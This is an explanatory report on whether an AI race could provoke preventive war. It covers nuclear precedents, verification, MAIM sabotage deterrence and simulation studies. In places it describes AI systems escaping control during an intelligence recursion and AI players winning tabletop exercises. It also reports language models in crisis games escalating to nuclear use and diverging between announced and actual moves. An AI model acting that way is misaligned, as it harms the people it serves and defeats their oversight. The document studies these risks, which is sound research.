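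Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. Most occurred during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, the exchanges between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. An older article in Good Authority counted two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It attributed the absence of an Israeli strike on Iran partly to the two countries never having fought directly. They exchanged missile and air strikes for the first time in 2024, and the attack on Iran's nuclear sites followed the next year. This fits the statistical finding, but Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences in 2024, which made an attack less risky.

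Governments considered many attacks that they did not carry out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme but settled for a deal that delayed a North Korean test until 2006.

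Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation deterred attackers. Case histories suggest otherwise. American officials cited the military consequences when they considered attacking China and North Korea, and Indian officials worried about international opinion. The findings may differ partly because the data include attacks that governments only planned, and these concerns can have little effect on whether officials draw up a plan but a large effect on whether a president approves it.

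A more serious limitation for AI is that every target in the sample lacked nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both have them. Governments have considered striking nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but Fuhrmann's survey includes only one actual attack on such a state. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during a war, and missed by a wide margin. On the three conditions alone, an American government might feel threatened by a Chinese lead, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic and their interests diverge. All three conditions also held in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but the United States did not attack.

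### What changes when the programme is AI

Scholars disagree about how far this history applies to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends Fearon's argument to a state close to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop apparently harmless research. They add that a government might still risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

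Looking harmless may protect AI companies less than it seems to. Israel bombed Osirak even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and IAEA safeguards covered it. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, which a West German firm was helping to build. The attackers cared more about what they thought a facility could become than about its official use. Private ownership does complicate a threat, because a government may not control, or even know, what its companies are doing. If a rival demands a halt, the government may first have to work out how to impose one.

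Bombs also do less damage to software than to reactors. An air raid on a reactor destroys the means of making plutonium, but an AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places, and its staff would still know how they trained it. States have also targeted people with technical knowledge. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national programmes for weapons of mass destruction. For AI, the physical target is computing power. Destroying a large data centre would slow a developer down until replacement chips and power arrived, but leading developers use many sites, and attacks on nuclear programmes worked best where one building was indispensable.

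Time matters more than any of these. Washington debated China's programme for about three years and Israel worried about Osirak for at least as long, so both had time to gather intelligence, approach possible partners and rehearse. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years, and the United States survived the mistake. In an intelligence explosion lasting weeks, a far smaller error could lead a government to attack too late or in response to a threat that did not exist.

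AI could change the cost of war, which in the worked example determines whether an attack can ever be worthwhile. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security officials, considers what would happen if AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. In that scenario, other countries might be able to find the submarines that the United States relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack within a decade. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. But a government that merely feared losing its deterrent would have a reason to act early, while it could still threaten retaliation.

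Pruet and colleagues consider the early Cold War the closest precedent, although they treat AI as a general-purpose technology more like the telegraph than a weapon. They note that a stable Cold War order took decades and a great deal of luck to build.

### Whether anyone could verify limits on AI

The case for verification rests on the physical scale of frontier training, which needs thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors check it. Operators would keep tamper-evident logs, a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories, and chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how they had been used without revealing the training method. The agreement would provide warning without capping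 either side's capability, so each side would give up less than under a pause. Officials could also draw on it in the current talks between Washington and Beijing.

Counting chips is easier than establishing what they are used for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control, and Daley applies its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and obviously military, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI has features of both, because a data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same machines inside may be used for a commercial product, safety research or an intelligence programme.

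Inspectors trying to tell these apart would face a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because chip use and network traffic could reveal how a laboratory trains its models, which sites do secret work and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new monitoring tools, including AI, can also make monitoring more useful for espionage, and that much depends on whether the inspected state can see and control what the other side collects. Daley fears a spiral in which a state limits access to protect its secrets, its rival remains unsure and demands more access, and the new demand makes the first state more worried about spying.

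Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, they call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change for an inspector to see. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the treaty, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips and chipmaking tools.

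Their point about uses is sound, and it rules out any treaty that permits some applications of a model and forbids others. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training, which applies to the machines rather than to how people later use the model. Their alternative also depends on tracking chips. They describe smuggling through third countries and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through cloud services, and both would hamper treaty inspectors as much as they hamper export controls. Versailles is a weak precedent for their claim about detection, because the other powers knew of Germany's violations and chose not to act.

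Computing power may also become a worse measure of danger. More efficient methods let a developer reach the same capability with a smaller training run, and models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training, without a new run to declare. A threshold would need to be revised often, and each revision would reopen the argument about how much certainty is enough. That argument is political as well as technical. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

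The experts who designed the monitoring system for a later, comprehensive test ban spent two decades testing it. Daley proposes that American and Chinese specialists begin short joint trials now to find out what candidate methods detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. The warning must be fast because an alarm that comes after a developer has trained and copied a model is too late to stop it. Even a fast and discreet system would need two willing governments. Daley expects them to want mutual warning only while neither believes a temporary lead could become permanent, because a leader that believed this would lose by revealing its progress.

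## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that expects a rival's AI lead to become permanent might threaten to damage the rival's project before it is finished. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a national strategy around this threat. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which no state bids for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

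In their paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises it, and they recommend that governments make those threats orderly enough to prevent a war. A reader can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

### Why rivals would threaten sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics. They first argue that if only one state had superintelligence, its AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than any other country could find defences, and might even find a way to disarm other nuclear powers. The state could promise its rivals that it would use this power peacefully, but nobody could hold it to the promise, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

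The state might also lose control of what it builds. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to a sudden lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all AI research and development autonomously. People would then have little oversight of how each system designed the next. A system that escaped control would threaten every country, including the developer's allies. So even a government that doubts AI can make anyone dominant might want to stop a rival's recursion.

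The argument also requires sabotage to be easier than defence. Frontier training depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories protect their information poorly, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would put into research.

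If all this is true, a leading state should expect an attack when it tries to pull far ahead, and should prefer to hold back or negotiate. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely this is if the United States leads. It gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, the paper gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If they do, it gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them matter. Lowering each by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%.

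### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions. On this ladder, a state starts with spying and covert disruption, moves on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder action was enough.

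Several other measures are meant to keep deterrence stable. Governments would discuss which AI projects they could not tolerate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would let outsiders verify that a site was serving customers and not running a recursion. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

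Under the advice on protection, a government would leave its most valuable research within an adversary's reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, says security must be strong enough to keep advanced models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Such a level may exist today, because intelligence services have far more resources than criminals. AI that made every attacker more skilled would narrow that gap.

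### Red lines

A red line is an action that a state warns it will answer with force or some other penalty. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that a red line works only if a rival cannot reach its goal without crossing it, and the state that drew it can explain it in advance and see when someone crosses it. Such a line is hard to draw for AI research because a developer can automate slightly more of its work each month without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raise the same problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

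Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific red line, and that vaguer lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If two governments misunderstand each other, a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

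The reply rebuts the claim that deterrence needs a precise threshold. But everyone would notice a national blackout or an invasion of Taiwan, even though the United States deliberately leaves its response to an invasion unclear. With AI, the triggering event is itself unclear. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development but ran none of it with full autonomy. If recursion requires full autonomy, it had not begun, but a rival that waited for proof of full autonomy could act too late.

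MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Abecassis and other MIRI researchers later developed the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes limits on computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. However, an earlier line rules out more harmless or useful AI development.

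### Seeing a breakthrough in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could easily watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more, as the release of DeepSeek-R1 suggested. Frontier research is also spread across many laboratories and sites. A state might spread false information to look further behind than it is. A spy who can check a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival has good reason to treat all spying as theft.

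Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja answer that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that deterrence would work. A threat deters a leader only if the leader expects to be safe when it holds back. If its rival cannot tell a recursion from a new product, the leader may be attacked either way, so it has less reason to hold back. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

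MIRI points out that a recursion might also finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence. Nothing measured so far contradicts them, since even the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is far from an explosion within days. If a recursion did take only two weeks, however, deterrence would have to rely on earlier red lines, which work only if governments have set them beforehand. In a slow takeoff, a rival that has years to copy or steal the leader's advances may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. Delaney therefore thinks MAIM's logic fits best when takeoff lasts from months to years.

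### Whether sabotage would stop a determined leader

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably work. A developer could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over hidden and well-defended sites. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues thought neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert methods are also limited, because developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

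Hendrycks and Khoja answer that dispersal and heavy protection would take a long time and slow the leader down. This is convincing for today's huge training sites, but less so as a developer gets closer to its goal, because a government that thinks it is two months from dominance will accept almost any sacrifice to finish.

The RAND researchers had a more basic objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is also the worst that successful sabotage would do to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and that finishing the project costs 5. If the rival's sabotage has a probability s of stopping the project, carrying on is worth

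100(1 − s) − 5

Stopping is worth 0 to the leader, so it stops only if s is above 95%. Two changes would make the threat more effective. If the attack also did 50 worth of damage outside the AI project, the leader would stop once s passed 45%. If the rival instead promised to stop its own project in return, and the leader valued this at 20, the threshold would be 75%. With both changes, it would be 25%.

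In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the threat might not prevent superintelligence. They argue that it would still steer a leader away from the riskiest methods and force it to devote resources to defence. If the leader hardened its project despite repeated warnings, its rivals would also have clear evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real but do not answer the RAND objection. The example suggests that threatening only to sabotage AI projects will rarely deter a leader that badly wants superintelligence, and that rivals must also threaten wider punishment or offer mutual restraint. MIRI warns that wider punishment is much more likely to get out of control.

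### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

The country leading in AI can also deter a rival from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. A conventional missile strike would be more dangerous than a cyberattack, because the United States might be unable to tell before impact that the missiles were not nuclear.

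Hendrycks and Khoja respond that without cooperation, rational states would escalate over superintelligence anyway, and that an agreed ladder would at least make their warnings clearer. Their argument assumes that governments already see a rival's AI programme as a threat to their survival. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found that neither the United States nor China seemed to. American officials believed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy would matter as much as having the best model. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could create a fear that does not yet exist.

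In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja also compared MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison now looks weak because a much larger war followed within months, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the objection that MAIM is unlike MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker, and weapons that survive a first strike, and find that MAIM lacks most of them. But MAD deters by retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM deters by pre-emption. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state can disrupt a rival's project without a surviving arsenal, and that the rival loses the project whether or not it knows who was responsible. MAIM's differences from MAD are therefore not enough to show that it fails.

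Mazarr argues that the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Anonymous sabotage also conflicts with the escalation ladder, because a leader that does not know who damaged its project cannot tell whose demands it has to meet.

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. This approach makes sense if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. If one country could leap ahead within weeks, the same protection would remove its rivals' last means of stopping it.

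### Whether an AI lead would defeat nuclear deterrence

A rival has a strong reason to attack only if it expects the leader's AI to disempower it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this would happen, because the rival might stay close behind, steal the leader's model, or keep a nuclear force able to retaliate. The nuclear force is the strongest reason for doubt, since a country that could still destroy several of the leader's cities would be difficult to conquer, however good the leader's AI.

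Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to physically disable every launcher would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. An attack that disabled 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's in 2025, would leave 30. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting the original paper to AI safety researchers, acknowledges that undermining nuclear deterrence would be difficult.

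Hendrycks and Khoja argue the other side, relying more on the speed of invention than on any single weapon. They expect a state with sole access to superintelligence to keep developing and fielding new technology faster than others can respond. Better missile defences, undersea sensors and cyberweapons might together disarm a rival even if none could do so alone. Mazarr objects that many military gains would take years because scientific discoveries need testing and new equipment needs factories.

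On this evidence, a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would probably survive an intelligence explosion that lasted weeks, because nobody could build and deploy the weapons needed to disable it that quickly. Its survival over the following decade is much less certain. The ability to retaliate would also do little to protect a country from economic decline or the loss of its allies. Delaney adds that a leading country able to win any confrontation might still suffer heavy losses, and might prefer to trade with its rival and leave it alone.

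A working nuclear force weakens the case for MAIM, because a rival that trusts its own weapons has less to fear from another state's lead in AI, and a leader with nuclear weapons is dangerous to attack. The state most likely to strike is therefore one whose nuclear weapons work now but might not in a few years. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because Russia, unlike China, cannot hope to catch up in AI.

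### Two weeks to decide

Suppose an intelligence service reports signs that a foreign developer has fully automated its research. Its analysts believe that if the report is right, the developer will have a decisive advantage in two weeks. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the decision works.

Before the report, the government put the chance of such a breakthrough at 5%. Its service would pick up signs like these in 80% of real cases, but also in 10% of cases where nothing dangerous was happening. The probability that the warning is true is therefore

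(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

A fairly good intelligence service has produced a warning that is more likely to be false than true, simply because real breakthroughs are rare.

Suppose the government assigns a loss of 100 to domination by the leader and the same loss to a major war. Covert disruption has a 30% chance of stopping the breakthrough and a 2% chance of starting a war. An immediate strike has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of starting a war. The government can also spend a week gathering evidence and strike only if the warning proves true. Waiting would lower the strike's chance of success to 40%, because the leader would have had time to copy its work elsewhere.

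| Choice | Loss if the warning is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss at 30% | Expected loss at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Disrupt covertly at once | 72 | 2 | 23 | 58 |
| Strike at once | 60 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Wait a week, then strike if confirmed | 70 | 0 | 21 | 56 |

If the government thinks the warning is 30% likely to be true, it should wait. An immediate strike is the better choice only if that probability is above 50%. If the strike's chance of success fell below about 33% during the extra week, or if the new evidence didn't show whether the warning was true, covert disruption would be the better choice.

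A missed breakthrough does ten times as much harm as a strike on a false alarm, 100 units against 10, but false alarms are far more common. In 1,000 situations of this kind, there would be 50 real breakthroughs. The service would miss ten of them and raise 95 false alarms. If the government struck after every warning, the missed breakthroughs would do 1,000 units of harm in total and the strikes on false alarms 950. Those strikes would also start nine or ten wars with countries that had not tried to gain dominance. Arnold calls the harm from missing a real threat existential, and leaders who think only of that harm would strike on very weak evidence.

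The loss from war matters more than any other number here. If a nuclear war would be five times as bad as domination, an immediate strike would bring a loss of 100 even if the warning was true, the same as doing nothing. Striking after a week would bring a loss of 110. The government would then have no reason to strike, and a leader that understood this would not believe its threats.

Besides spying, the government could use the week to ask the leader's government for an explanation and for access to the data centre. A leader with nothing to hide would have a reason to agree, but might still refuse to protect its research secrets. A refusal would be strong evidence if it breached an existing inspection agreement, but much weaker evidence otherwise. A leader that learned of the suspicion might also start copying its models to safer places in case of an attack, which would look exactly like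 preparation for a bid.

### Threats in support of a slowdown

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path towards cooperation. Wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to halt development unless they could detect and stop violations, and the ability to sabotage would give them some means of enforcement while inspection methods improved. Threats and agreements can also strengthen each other. In the earlier example, a promise of mutual restraint reduced the success rate that sabotage needed from 95% to 75%. MIRI points out that the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs that access to know when to carry out the threat.

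The most detailed plan that combines the two is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". A developer would then struggle to gain a large lead through secret methods, which removes much of the uncertainty in the two-week case.

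Because the governments do not trust each other, they would jointly control new chips, know where existing ones were, and audit each other's data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The final safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", which Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls a version of MAIM. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same conditions. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres and stop the messages.

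This design meets two of the main objections to MAIM, because each country would know where the other's computing power was and be able to destroy it. But it is far harder to bring about, since both governments would have to put some of their most valuable assets at a rival's mercy.

Forethought sympathises with the plan but worries about what would happen if it failed. Under it, software progress would pause from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing, to roughly 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that took a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation could be too late.

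The injured country might also decide not to carry out its threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own too. Both countries would lose much of their economies as well, because their factories and robots would be just as exposed. In the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some chips in protected storage, with China holding 8% of all stored chips and the United States 80%. After mutual destruction, China would therefore have a tenth as much computing power as the United States instead of more than half. A Chinese government that feared losing the race more than losing control of AI might race instead.

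Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the destruction themselves if they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms much more dangerous. If an automatic system had a one in 10,000 chance each day of wrongly detecting a violation, it would have about a 31% chance of making at least one such mistake over ten years. In the two-week case, a government could spend a week checking before it acted. Forethought's alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly, so that an explosion after a broken agreement would be slower and leave more time to check.

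## Experiments, exercises and scenarios

Experiments and exercises put people in a simulated race and record what they do. The players know that no real data centre is at stake, so their choices are weak evidence of how a chief executive or a president would act. But those choices can reveal habits that game-theory models of rational rivals leave out, and exercises allow theft, sabotage and threats, which most of the models exclude.

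### A race between pairs of strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. It paired people online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward and an Unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

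The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race:

Chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

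The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected that a person's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble before the race, would predict Unsafe choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict whether they would.

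The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between groups is hard to interpret because the three groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

The prize may explain why a higher maximum risk mattered so little. The table gives each player's expected earnings in units, calculated from the rules and assuming a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

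| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe moves | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | A single Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

One Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. The smallest lead also wins everything in *Racing to the Precipice*. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe move in nine rounds brings only a 10% chance of a setback. The temptation to edge ahead of a careful rival was therefore almost the same in every group, although two players who always chose Unsafe lost far more when the maximum was 90%.

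### How players responded to each other

After the two hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (the regression coefficient is 0.607, and e^0.607 is about 1.8). A player who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 65% of the time. The effect is smaller in the type of regression that the researchers had preregistered. There the coefficient is 0.282, so the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

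The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

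None of this establishes that one player's move caused the other's reply, because each choice depends on everything both players have done since the start. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this. For example, a pair that began badly might have continued badly whatever either player did in the fourth round.

The participants also could not negotiate, sabotage a rival or impose sanctions, so a player who saw an Unsafe move could only choose whether to match it. A setback, unlike an AI disaster, hurt only the player who suffered it. Both players saw each other's moves, progress and risk after every round. Since nobody played without this information, the experiment cannot show whether visible progress makes a race safer or more dangerous.

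### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. They first repeated the main human analysis on the public data and obtained almost identical coefficients, so the calculation is sound even if its interpretation is uncertain.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 54% of the time, and three Google Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time.

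GPT-5.4-nano did not play like a person, although it looks almost human on this measure. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 followed a nearly fixed rule, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players varied much more. Grouping similar sequences of play revealed eleven common patterns. About 13% of the sequences, including half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People produced all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three cautious ones.

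The models were also easy to steer. When a sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' own appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. An experimenter could therefore get nearly any level of recklessness from a model by choosing the description, and the result would be weak evidence of how companies behave.

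It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Stronger models would probably do better. Still, a model can make a sensible-looking move without having tracked who is ahead, which is what a study of visible leads needs to measure.

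### Language models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, is the crisis simulation most relevant to this subject. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

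In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model surrendered or gave way on the substance of the dispute, although some temporarily reduced the violence. Threats provoked a stronger counter-threat more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

The last result is suggestive, because a government that believes a rival will gain a decisive advantage in two weeks also faces a deadline, but it concerns a language model. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises in which leaders made threats and then backed down. A simulation that produces nuclear use in 95% of games clearly lacks something that restrained those leaders. The models had no cities to lose and no officials who might refuse an order.

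An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), compared how 214 national security experts playing in teams and language models simulating such teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two broadly agreed on many actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and their simulated discussions contained hardly any real disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. In the race game, where people also behaved differently from the models, a similar description changed almost everything.

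Simulations of this kind can suggest ideas to test on people, such as the effect of a deadline, but they cannot provide the probability that a president would bomb a data centre. They will be directly useful if officials start asking AI models for advice in a crisis, because the way those models respond to threats will then affect how the government responds.

### Exercises with people around a table

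In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies while a game master describes events and the results of their actions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Roles include the leading AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, European governments and people worried about AI safety. One player represents the AI systems and may draw their goals at random, so the others don't know whether the AI is on their side. A session can last more than six hours.

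The AI Futures Project published the scenario but not a record of each exercise, and it gives no count of how often players cooperated, stole, sabotaged or fought. It says the exercises forced its researchers to be much more concrete than in an ordinary discussion, which is a good reason to hold them but not a measured result.

Two later exercises of the same type changed the starting assumptions. In one, the American president was far more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers actually expected, and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and everyone else behaved as the organisers expected. China had much less leverage than the United States, and the AI systems won easily. One game of each kind is weak evidence, but the results suggest that the leading country's attitude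 can matter more than the follower's.

Intelligence Rising is an older and more formal game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a group of academics has been developing it since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives in a tabletop game with cards and dice. The teams include the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The academics who designed the rules also ran many of the sessions and interpreted the results.

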